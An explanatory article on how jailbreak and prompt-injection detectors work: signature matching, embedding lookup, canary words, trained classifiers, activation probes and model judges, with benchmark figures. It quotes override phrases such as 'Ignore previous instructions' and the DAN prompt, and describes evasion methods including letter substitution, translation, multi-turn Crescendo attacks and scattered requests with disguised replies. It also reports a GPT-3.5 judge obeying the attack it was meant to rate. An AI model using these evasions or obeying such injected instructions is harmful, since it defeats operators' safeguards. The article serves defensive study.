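People who copy a jailbreak often shorten it, correct its spelling or add a sentence. Near-duplicate matching measures how much of the known text survives. One common method splits each text into overlapping sequences of three words. If $A$ is the set of sequences in the stored template and $B$ is the set in the new message, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

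the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either.

A 300-word template has 298 such sequences, if none repeats. If a user adds a 60-word question at the end, the message has 358. The two texts share 298, so their similarity is 298/358, or about 0.83. A longer question would lower the score even though the template is intact, so it is often better to divide by the size of $A$ alone, which gives 1 here. Changing one word in the middle of the template removes three sequences and lowers that score only to 295/298, or about 0.99. A thorough paraphrase shares few sequences and scores near zero.

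Comparing every message with every stored template becomes slow as the collection grows. A technique called MinHash reduces each message and template to a short list of numbers that a program can compare quickly, though the resulting similarity score is slightly inexact.

The open-source detector Rebuff scores how closely parts of a prompt match its stored phrases and, by default, raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.75. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, found that this scan can still match phrases when some letters are substituted, but takes far longer than a YARA scan.

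### Similarity to stored attacks

Near-duplicate matching still compares words. To match by meaning, a monitor can use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Developers train these models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors $u$ and $v$ agree in direction:

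$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The monitor stores the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of known attacks and flags a message with vector $u$ if

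$$\max_j \cos(u, v_j) \ge \tau,$$

where the operator chooses the threshold $\tau$.

Some tools use cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) and flag small values. Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, the documentation of another open-source detector, shows a scan of the prompt "Ignore previous instructions". The nearest stored text is the same phrase, at a distance of almost zero, followed by "Ignore earlier instructions" at 0.032 and "Ignore prior instructions" at 0.045. An exact string search would not have matched the prompt to either of the last two.

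The right threshold depends on the embedding model and the traffic. Gakh and Bahsi found that the default settings of both Vigil and Rebuff raised many false alarms on harmless prompts. In their tests, the best threshold was a distance of about 0.17 for Vigil and a similarity of about 0.83 for Rebuff, which are equivalent. An operator who switches embedding models has to recompute every stored vector, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

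Running the embedding model usually accounts for most of the computation. Comparing one message with 10,000 stored vectors of 768 numbers each takes about 7.7 million multiplications, which a modern processor finishes in a few milliseconds. Message length is more of a problem, because two of the four embedding models in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) accept at most 512 tokens, and long role-play templates can exceed that. The operator can split the message into pieces and look up each one, but this takes more computation. Splitting also helps when a long payload would otherwise move the whole message's vector away from that of the stored template.

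Embedding lookup combines features of signatures and classifiers. Like a signature database, it stores known attacks, which an analyst can add or delete at any time. But a trained model measures how similar two texts are, and nobody can tell from the numbers why it rates them as close. Detection also depends on which attacks are stored. When Gakh and Bahsi disguised prompts by substituting characters, the lookup missed many of them, and adding disguised examples to the database let it catch nearly all of those it had missed.

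Galinkin and Sablotny, researchers at NVIDIA, moved closer to classification by storing harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks. Their collection held 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts, of which they kept a fifth for validation. For each new message they found the nearest stored prompts, counted jailbreaks as positive and harmless prompts as negative, and took the average. Averaging the ten nearest prompts would not flag a message whose closest match is a jailbreak but whose next nine are harmless, although a lookup using only the closest match would. This method is a simple classifier known as nearest neighbours. The researchers then trained other classifiers on the same embeddings. Once trained, these don't consult the stored prompts, so their decisions can't be traced to a particular known attack.

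### Canary words

A canary word is a random string that a developer hides in the system prompt, the instructions that an application gives the model before the user's first message. The detector runs an ordinary string search on the model's output, and a match means that the model has probably revealed those instructions. Vigil's default canary has 16 hexadecimal digits, which allows about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ different strings, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely.

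A canary word in the system prompt can show that the prompt has leaked, but it doesn't detect a jailbreak in which someone gets the model to explain how to make a weapon without asking about its instructions. Vigil can also use canary words in reverse to detect prompt injections that give the model a new task. The system prompt tells the model to include the canary word in every reply, and a reply without it suggests that the model has stopped following its original instructions.

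A simple canary check can miss leaked instructions. When Gakh and Bahsi tested Vigil and Rebuff, the model revealed its instructions but almost always left out the canary. Both tools put the canary before the instructions, and the researchers suspect that the model didn't treat it as part of them. Vigil also surrounds the canary with symbols that look like code comment markers. The check worked much better after the researchers added a sentence to Rebuff's system prompt telling the model to give out the canary only when someone asks for its instructions. A search for the plain string can still miss a reply that contains translated or encoded instructions.

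When a prompt causes a canary to leak, Rebuff can also store the prompt's embedding so that it can recognise similar prompts later through embedding lookup.

### Vigil, Rebuff and NOVA

Vigil and Rebuff both combine signatures with trained models, and both use embedding lookup and canary words. Vigil also has YARA rules, a classifier and a check of how much the reply differs from the prompt. Rebuff also has its scored phrase search and uses a general-purpose language model to rate each prompt.

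Vigil's developer recommends flagging a prompt only when several scanners agree, whereas Rebuff's developers suggest raising an alarm when any one scanner flags it. Gakh and Bahsi object to requiring agreement between embedding lookup and a classifier. If the classifier recognises a new kind of attack, the lookup has no stored example to match, so no alarm is raised. They propose letting a YARA or lookup match raise an alarm by itself, and requiring agreement only between the two trained models, which make more false alarms. Vigil can also add prompts to its database automatically when enough scanners flag them. Requiring agreement is more useful for these additions, since a harmless prompt in the database would cause further false positives.

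Neither Vigil nor Rebuff is a good choice for a new production system. Vigil's documentation still calls it an experimental alpha version. Its creator, Adam Swanda, who is also the first author of the Cisco paper, told Help Net Security (*Vigil*) that it was more a demonstration of what is possible than something to use directly in production. Vigil's code had not changed since 31 January 2024 when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked it in spring 2025. Rebuff's last release was also in January 2024, and its developer, Protect AI, archived the project on 16 May 2025, according to AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools. Anyone can still run either program, but would have to supply newer attacks for it to match against.

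A developer known as fr0gger published NOVA in March 2025. According to fr0gger, its rules resemble YARA's but can contain three kinds of test: keywords or regular expressions, a phrase with a similarity threshold, and a question for a language model. Each rule has a condition that combines its tests. For example, a rule can flag a prompt if it contains an exact phrase, or if its meaning is close enough to an example and a language model also judges it suspicious. The language model test takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds, hundreds of times as long as a keyword search.

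The framework was labelled a beta version in 2025, and the newest release listed by PyPI (2025), the main index of Python packages, is from 13 April of that year. But the project has since grown into a group of tools called Nova Hunting, with a public rule collection and a catalogue of hostile prompts. One of the tools, Nova-tracer, checks what Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads from files and other sources. It warns the agent about suspicious text but doesn't block it. skill-veil, a separate security tool, also loads NOVA's public rules, so a signature that one analyst writes can protect users of several products.

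### Repeatable results, explanations and quick changes

A signature always returns the same result for the same text, so an analyst can run a new rule on stored messages and know exactly which ones it would have flagged. Attackers benefit too, because wording that gets past a rule once will keep getting past it until someone changes the rule. Embedding lookup is equally repeatable while its model and database stay fixed, except that some large databases use approximate searches that occasionally miss the nearest entry. Tests that rely on a general-purpose language model are less dependable. When Rebuff used GPT-3.5 to rate certain attacks, the model followed the instructions in the attack and returned text instead of the expected number.

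An analyst can also see why a signature matched. In Vigil's sample scan, the YARA result names the rule "InstructionBypass_vigil", and the lookup result lists the stored phrases with their distances. The classifier reports only a score of 0.993 against a threshold of 0.98. An analyst who disagrees with the YARA match can open the rule and find the phrase responsible, but can't tell from the classifier's score what to correct.

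Analysts can add, tighten or remove a signature without training a model. If each rule raises its own alerts, adding one doesn't change the results of the others. Changing the normalisation step is riskier because it alters the text that every rule is checked against. Retraining a classifier takes more time and computing power, and Swanda and colleagues warn that the new version may block inputs that the old one allowed. They still expect classifiers to handle new wording better, so Cisco uses YARA rules for immediate protection and generates examples of the same attacks to train its classifiers.

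## What signatures catch and what they miss

Signatures catch jailbreak attempts because many people copy a template instead of writing their own. *Do Anything Now* (2023), the study behind the JailbreakHub collection, covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users shared on forums and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Nearly four in five of the accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once. The researchers sorted the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 groups, about nine in ten of which had fewer than nine prompts. On average, the prompts in each of these small groups came from two accounts over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for each larger group.

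An analyst who takes a week to find a widely shared jailbreak template and write a signature for it can expect people to keep posting variants for about six more months. A signature for a template that only two people have posted may never match anyone else's prompts.

People may also keep using a template after they stop posting new versions. One of the largest groups contains DAN ("do anything now"), a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. New versions stopped appearing after October 2023, but participants in a later red-team contest still used DAN, according to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025). With one unusually easy task excluded, DAN succeeded 31.8% of the time, more than any other strategy that combined several techniques.

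Prompt injections on web pages are repetitive too. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected servers for 3,963 typical phrases. They confirmed 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. That figure probably overstates the repetition, because a search for known phrases can't find injections that use other words, and some sites repeat one text on every page. One template appeared 1,463 times on two sites. Website owners are also a different group from chatbot users, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how repetitive attacks in production traffic are.

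### Key phrases in JailbreakHub

*JailbreaksOverTime* gives a rough idea of how much a few phrases can catch. To find the universal jailbreaks among 2,674 JailbreakHub prompts, the researchers first used keywords and regular expressions to discard 1,036 role-play prompts. They then used regular expressions to search for phrases they had noticed often appear in popular universal jailbreaks, such as "if you have understood". They checked all 318 matches by hand and confirmed 223 (70%) as universal jailbreaks.

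This 70% is precision, because it is a share of the matches. Recall also depends on how many jailbreaks the expressions missed. The researchers labelled the other 1,320 prompts by hand and found 715 more universal jailbreaks. The expressions had therefore caught 223 of 938, or about 24%. Recall is lower than this if any of the 1,036 discarded prompts were universal jailbreaks.

The 70% is also not far above chance, since universal jailbreaks made up 57% of the 1,638 prompts that remained after the first step. Neither percentage carries over to production traffic, where jailbreaks are much rarer but few harmless prompts resemble them so closely. The researchers were also only trying to reduce their labelling work, and an analyst who wanted to catch every template would have written many more expressions.

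### Vigil, Rebuff and LLM Guard tested on prompt leaks

Gakh and Bahsi tested Vigil, Rebuff and LLM Guard, which relies on a single classifier. Their attacks were prompt leaks, a kind of prompt injection that tries to make an application reveal its system prompt. They built a chatbot that answers questions about documents and kept only attacks that reliably worked on it. The 11,000 attacks form 11 classes of equal size, which use five techniques alone or in combination:

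- a plain request for the system prompt
- an order to ignore earlier instructions
- a long run of repeated characters
- a demand that the reply begin with words of agreement
- the replacement of letters with similar-looking symbols

The researchers also ran 1,000 harmless requests through each scanner.

| Scanner | Tool | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YARA rules | Vigil | 24.8% | 0% |
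| Scored phrase search | Rebuff | 33% | 0% |
| Embedding lookup | Vigil | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| Embedding lookup | Rebuff | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| Embedding lookup with disguised examples added | Rebuff | 93% | 0.6% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.98 | Vigil | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.999 | Vigil | 96.8% | 1.4% |
| Classifier, fixed threshold | LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | Rebuff | 91.4% | 49.9% |
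| GPT-4o as judge | Rebuff | 86.8% | 2.1% |
| Canary word, default | Vigil and Rebuff | 0–1% | Not given |
| Canary word, with added instructions | Rebuff | 72% | Not given |

Vigil also compares each prompt with the model's reply, but the scores for harmless prompts were so scattered that no threshold worked.

Vigil's YARA rules mainly match orders to ignore earlier instructions. Three of the 11 classes contained such an order undisguised, so the researchers expected a recall of 27.3%. Actual recall was lower because some prompts used the verb "disobey", which no rule included. If all the matches came from those three classes, the rules caught about 91% of the attacks they were meant for and none of the others.

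Rebuff's phrase search tolerates small differences, so it also caught some orders to ignore instructions that had altered letters. But seven classes, or 64% of the attacks, contained such an order in some form, and the search had a recall of 33%, so it missed about half of those attacks.

Neither the YARA rules nor the phrase search flagged any of the 1,000 harmless prompts, though a false positive rate of up to about 0.3% would be consistent with that result. The prompts were ordinary requests to the document chatbot, so the test provides little evidence of how often either method would flag harmless prompts that quote attacks.

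The scanners with adjustable thresholds may look better here than they would in use, because the researchers chose several thresholds using the same prompts they tested on. Thresholds also explain most of the difference between the Vigil and LLM Guard classifiers, which ran the same model. LLM Guard's threshold was fixed at 0.92.

The researchers also tested each tool as a whole. Vigil raised an alarm if its YARA rules or canary check fired, or if its classifier and embedding lookup both flagged an attack. It caught 83.8% of the attacks with no false alarms. Rebuff caught 98.1% with a false positive rate of 3.4%, but only after the researchers repaired its canary check and error handling.

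These percentages apply only partly to jailbreaks, which can carry any payload, whereas attempts to leak a prompt all have the same goal. The jailbreak prompts in *Do Anything Now* averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, so an analyst has more phrases to choose from. Rules written from jailbreak templates might do much better than 24.8% on copies of those templates.

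Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, also found high precision and low recall on prompt injections in general. A set of 75 hand-written regular expressions for ten kinds of attack had 99.2% precision but only 14.1% recall. The exact figures are doubtful. Corll reports them for a test set with 248 attacks, where 14.1% recall means 35 correct matches. Precision would then be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one, so the figures may come from a larger set.

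### How attacks get past a signature

An attacker who rewords a template defeats any signature that depends on the original words. Analysts can list alternative wordings, as Khodayari and colleagues did by swapping different verbs and nouns into known phrases. They can also base a rule on an odd detail that people tend to leave in, such as an invented name. Neither method works on a prompt written from scratch. In the contest described in *Guarding the Guardrails*, the technique that participants most often used alone was putting the request in a harmless-looking context. It was also the only technique that appeared in a successful attack on each of the nine tasks. Such contexts have no fixed wording to list, so operators need a classifier to detect them.

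Translation changes nearly every word in a message. The operator can translate messages before matching them, which adds some delay, or use an embedding model trained on many languages. Analysts also have fewer known attacks to work from in languages other than English. Corll reviewed 444 Russian entries to fill gaps in a collection and found only two examples of one kind of attack, both marginal. Unfamiliar language can also cause trouble for classifiers. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that they had to retrain a guardrail at the security company Sangfor for new techniques, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese.

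A signature compares characters, so altering or encoding them defeats it unless normalisation undoes the change first. Matching by meaning only partly solves this. Vigil's embedding lookup caught 85.9% of plain requests for the system prompt but only 55.9% of those with substituted letters. Gakh and Bahsi added disguised examples to Rebuff's database, which raised its recall on such requests from 71.8% to 99.7%. Recall on prompts with long runs of repeated characters, which they hadn't added, rose only from 71.2% to 75.9%.

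A program that checks each message separately may miss a template spread over several messages, because no single message contains enough of it to match. The operator can fix this by joining the user's messages before matching. Joining them doesn't help with Crescendo, because even the whole conversation contains no telltale phrase. Detecting Crescendo requires assessing where the conversation is heading or what the model has replied. Both *JailbreaksOverTime* and Gakh and Bahsi's study tested only single messages, so neither gives a recall figure for attacks spread over a conversation.

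Text signatures also miss instructions in images and audio, because text-only filters skip those parts of a request, as Future AGI's *What Is a Jailbreak (LLM)?* points out. The operator can extract the words with character recognition or speech transcription and run the usual signatures on the result. This catches a screenshot of a known template. If a picture conveys a request without readable words, the operator needs a detector that interprets images or a check on the model's reply.

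Analysts can't write a signature for an attack that nobody has seen. A classifier can catch a new attack if it resembles old ones, but this often fails too. The classifier in *JailbreaksOverTime* caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods absent from its training data. Operators therefore also need to look for harmful replies, whatever prompt produced them. Once an analyst has identified a new attack's template, a signature can still help by searching stored traffic for earlier uses.

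### False alarms

People who study, report or write about jailbreaks often quote them. A student may paste a template and ask why it works, and a moderator may ask the model to sort a list of suspicious prompts. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the problem with two prompts that both match a search for the same sentence. In the first, the sentence is an instruction to output a certain word. In the second, it is quoted in a question about whether it is a command.

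Khodayari and colleagues found that only 15,387 of 31,206 phrase matches (49%) were real injections. The rest came from pages such as tutorials, software documentation, source code and news articles about prompt injection. To tell them apart, the researchers used the 1,000 characters around each match to judge whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine. Sending quoted matches for a second check is safer than ignoring them automatically, because attackers could put their injections in quotation marks.

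That second check has to use the surrounding text, because many classifiers also mistake quoted attacks for real ones. Corll ran two classifiers on 2,386 security documents, many of which quote or discuss attacks. A simple classifier based on short character sequences flagged 51.9% of the documents, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Corll gives no such figure for the regular expressions.

Short signatures cause more false alarms than long ones. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test set of 339 harmless sentences that contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injections. A signature made of one such word would flag every sentence containing it. Some classifiers share this weakness to a lesser degree. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite classifier's false positive rate rose from 1.8% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% on those with three, while ShieldGemma flagged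 none of the sentences. With a signature, the analyst can at least see which word caused the false alarm and require a second phrase beside it.

Signatures are especially likely to flag harmless fiction because many jailbreaks ask the model to play a character. The DAN prompt, for example, contains the phrase "stay in character", which any player of a text adventure might type. *Do Anything Now* reports that most jailbreak prompts had embeddings close to those of ordinary role-play prompts. An embedding lookup with a loose threshold would therefore flag many games and stories, while a rule that requires several phrases from one template would be less likely to flag them. Lists of forbidden topics are even cruder and might flag "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", an example from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*.

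Requiring a signature to match more phrases doesn't prevent false positives when users paste a whole jailbreak template to study or teach it. An operator with many security researchers or teachers among its users should probably review matches instead of blocking them automatically.

### Are signatures obsolete?

Some companies that sell security and testing products argue that fixed rules can't keep up. Group-IB, which tracks criminal forums, counted 251 posts that requested or sold jailbreaks in the first nine months of 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. One seller offers a subscription called BRUTUS, with reusable templates for several models. Group-IB argues that fixed rules fall behind because such a seller can release a new version with different methods only weeks after someone flags the last one.

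But a subscription also gives many customers the same templates. If an analyst can get a copy and release a rule within a day, the rule could work against all of those customers for weeks. A signature may still be useful until the templates change, but Group-IB's example shows that defenders need to replace signatures constantly and need a way to obtain each new version of the templates.

A more serious objection is that a good classifier already catches most of what signatures catch. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) found that at least one safety filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique in its tests, although an operator may not be running the right filter. Gakh and Bahsi's results also suggest that signatures add little to a strong classifier. At its stricter threshold, Vigil's classifier alone had 96.8% recall and a 1.4% false positive rate. Their preferred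 combination of scanners, including the YARA rules, had 98.1% recall and a 1.6% false positive rate. The four other scanners together added 1.3 percentage points of recall, and it is unclear how much of that came from YARA.

In Corll's tests, the regular expressions took less than 1 millisecond per message, while Prompt Guard 2 typically took 49. However, using signatures to remove copied attacks first saves almost no computing time if nearly all traffic is harmless, since the classifier still has to read the harmless messages. The signatures' speed mainly means that an operator loses little by running them alongside the classifier, provided that they rarely raise false alarms.

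The better argument for signatures is that they reliably catch exact copies of known attacks. A retrained classifier could miss a jailbreak that the old version caught, but a signature for that jailbreak will still match. Signatures can also catch new attacks that the classifier hasn't yet learned to detect. This makes them worth having for templates that are already circulating, even if they add almost nothing to average recall on a benchmark.

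None of these recall figures come from production traffic. A search found no 2026 measurements of signature recall on real users' prompts, though it didn't cover every security company's reports. Ming and colleagues worked with live traffic at Sangfor, but the guardrail they evaluated is a trained model. Swanda and colleagues write that Cisco tracks its signatures' detection rates and false positives in real time, but their paper gives no figures. *JailbreaksOverTime* says that privacy restrictions prevented testing on model providers' traffic.

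An operator can roughly estimate the share of attacks its signatures catch by counting how many of the attacks confirmed in its logs, by any method, matched a signature. This estimate will usually be too high, because the logs also contain attacks that every method missed.

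## How classifier-based detection works

Developers use four main designs for jailbreak classifiers: a small model that reads the prompt, a model that reads both the prompt and the reply, a probe that reads the monitored model's activations, and a general-purpose model given written instructions for judging.

### Training data, scores and thresholds

To train a classifier, developers collect texts and label each one as harmful or harmless. A training program then adjusts the classifier's parameters until its scores, usually between 0 and 1, match the labels as closely as possible. Harmful texts may make up half the training examples but only a tiny share of real traffic, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a prompt has a 90% chance of being an attack.

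The operator chooses a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more attacks, as with the two thresholds for Vigil's classifier. Operators often choose a threshold by scoring a large sample of ordinary conversations and deciding what share of them the classifier may flag. To flag 0.1% of 100,000 conversations, the operator sets the threshold just below the 100th highest score.

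Good training examples are hard to find, since few real users ask how to build a biological weapon. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers avoid this problem by using synthetic data. Researchers write a constitution, a document that lists what the classifier should allow and block, and language models then write examples of both. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes an early training set of about 70,000 prompts. Half were requests for information about making biological weapons and half were harmless. The researchers also rewrote examples to resemble real attacks, for instance by translating them, putting them into a cipher or inserting them into jailbreak templates.

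With this method, developers can change the classifier's policy by editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining. However, the classifier learns only from situations that the people writing the constitution anticipated or the language models generated, and real users write differently from the generated examples.

### Classifiers that read the prompt

The simplest design is a small language model trained to label a prompt as harmful or not. LLM Guard's classifier and Meta's Prompt Guard work this way. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested versions that used 0.6% to 25% as much computation as the protected model.

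The researchers also built a classifier by retraining only the last layer of the protected model and reusing the computation from all its other layers. It detected attacks slightly better than the separate classifier that added 25% overhead, and by the researchers' rough estimate its own overhead was about 4%. However, nobody had attacked this classifier directly. The test attacks came from people trying to get past different classifiers on different models.

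A classifier that reads only the prompt can't tell what the model will answer, so the first Constitutional Classifiers used a second classifier that read only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two classes of attack that exploit this division. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking text. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply so that it looks harmless without the prompt.

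Such attacks often make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply. The gap between those two results suggests that attackers could find other versions that do less damage.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

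Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring the reply alongside the prompt as the model writes. A request scattered in pieces often becomes recognisable when the model starts to assemble them, and code words are easier to interpret beside the prompt that introduced them. Anthropic used its existing prompt classifier without any special training and gave it the reply as well.

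To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier.

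The exchange classifier's rate was about half as high, but two findings are too few to measure it precisely. Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions also took longer to find. Testers found four against the older pair, after 27 hours on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the older pair because a larger model processed every reply.

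### Probes

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe calculates a score from these numbers:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one token, and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. The product $w \cdot h$ is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The number $b$ shifts all scores up or down. Training determines both $w$ and $b$. The sum $w \cdot h + b$ is called the logit, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts it to a score between 0 and 1. With three activations, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, weights $w = (1.5, 0.5, -2)$ and $b = -1$, the logit is $3 - 0.5 - 1 - 1 = 0.5$ and the score is about 0.62. Real models have thousands of activations per layer.

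Probes need little extra compute because the monitored model has already calculated $h$. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Academic work on small open-weight models also suggests that activations contain useful evidence. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts produced distinguishable activation patterns in models such as GPT-J and Mistral. They then made a Llama model without safety training skip the layers where the difference was clearest. This stopped 78% of jailbreak attempts but disrupted the replies to 6% of harmless prompts, far too many for a public chatbot.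 A probe that only flags prompts carries less risk because it doesn't alter the model's replies.

A probe produces a score for each token, and the developer has to combine these scores into a verdict on the whole text. Averaging them can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. If 50 harmful tokens score 0.9 and the other 9,950 tokens in a document score 0.01, the average is only about 0.014. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but a single harmless token that scores high can trigger a false alarm.

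Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a moving average as a compromise. Each new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, and the highest average is the final score. One token with a score of 0.9 among zeros raises the average to 0.45, while three such tokens in a row raise it to about 0.79.

Training a probe to work during the reply is also difficult because the label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag that beginning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the logits over 16 tokens and gave the tokens with the highest logits the most weight in training. As a result, a low score at the start of a harmful exchange adds little to the training loss, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

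The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. When it used every layer of the model, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

### General-purpose models as judges

An operator can also describe the policy in a prompt and ask a general-purpose model whether a text violates it. This needs no training data, and the operator can change the policy by editing the prompt. The model usually returns a verdict without a score, so there may be no threshold to adjust. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues obtained a score by using the probability that the model assigned to the answer "harmful".

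The choice of model can matter more than the wording of the instructions. In the test of Rebuff, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o removed most of the false alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried eight alternative prompts for their judge and saw no significant improvement. They expect large models, being more general, to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than probes do. But judging every exchange with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service.

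### The cost of a two-stage system

Operators can avoid most of this cost by putting a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The expected cost per exchange is

$$c_1 + p \cdot c_2,$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ the cost of the second, and $p$ the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. If $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = 50$ and $p = 5\%$, the cost is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5, compared with 50 for running the second stage on everything.

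Since nearly all traffic is harmless, $p$ is almost the same as the first stage's false positive rate. The operator can tolerate a 5% rate because these false positives only lead to a second check. Raising the first threshold would save more money, but fewer attacks would reach the second stage. If the first stage passes on 98% of attacks and the second recognises 95% of those, the system catches about 93% of attacks (0.98 × 0.95).

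Two stages can also be more accurate than the second, stronger classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues sometimes saw this, and they think it was because the first stage cleared harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. They doubt that the advantage would survive a determined attacker. Anyone who finds a reliable way past the first stage never reaches the second.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

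The January 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers combines a probe with an exchange classifier. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{final} = 0.55\, z_{probe} + 0.45\, z_{classifier}.$$

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined logit is −0.25, or a score of about 0.44. The classifier can therefore outweigh a high probe score, though the probe still affects the result. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

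The researchers compared four systems. Computation is measured relative to the older pair of classifiers, and the last column is the share of production traffic each system refused.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
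| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system's clearest improvement is that it needs less computation. It uses about 1/40 as much as the single exchange classifier and about 1/8 as much as the two-stage system without a probe. In a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic. With a first stage that uses almost no computation, the formula above gives an 18-fold reduction from this step alone. Newer models and more efficient software can account for the rest, since they had already cut the second-stage classifier's computation to about a third.

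Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast the final design's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, with 0.38% for the original 2025 system. In their own comparison, however, the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so false alarms affected at most that share of queries, but the rate doesn't show how many of the refusals were mistakes.

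Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the required detail. This is strong evidence that breaking the system takes considerable effort, but only weak evidence that it is more robust than its predecessors. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for two exchange classifiers in stages, the average would have been 1.7.

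Paid testers can also miss jailbreaks that others find. None of them found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system without a probe to fully answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of work.

### Probes at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind also runs probes in public versions of Gemini, drawing on findings by Kramár and colleagues, who trained probes to detect prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that sought help with cyberattacks. The best probes in their study were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

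They also tested a two-stage system with two thresholds. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave better results than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Unlike Anthropic's arrangement, this system lets the probe flag a prompt by itself, which saves computation on obvious attacks but leaves the probe's mistakes uncorrected when its score is very low or very high.

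Long prompts caused the most trouble. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on them, and training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its token scores, for example by averaging over short windows of text and taking the highest result. This largely solved the length problem, but attackers who adapted still succeeded nearly as often as before.

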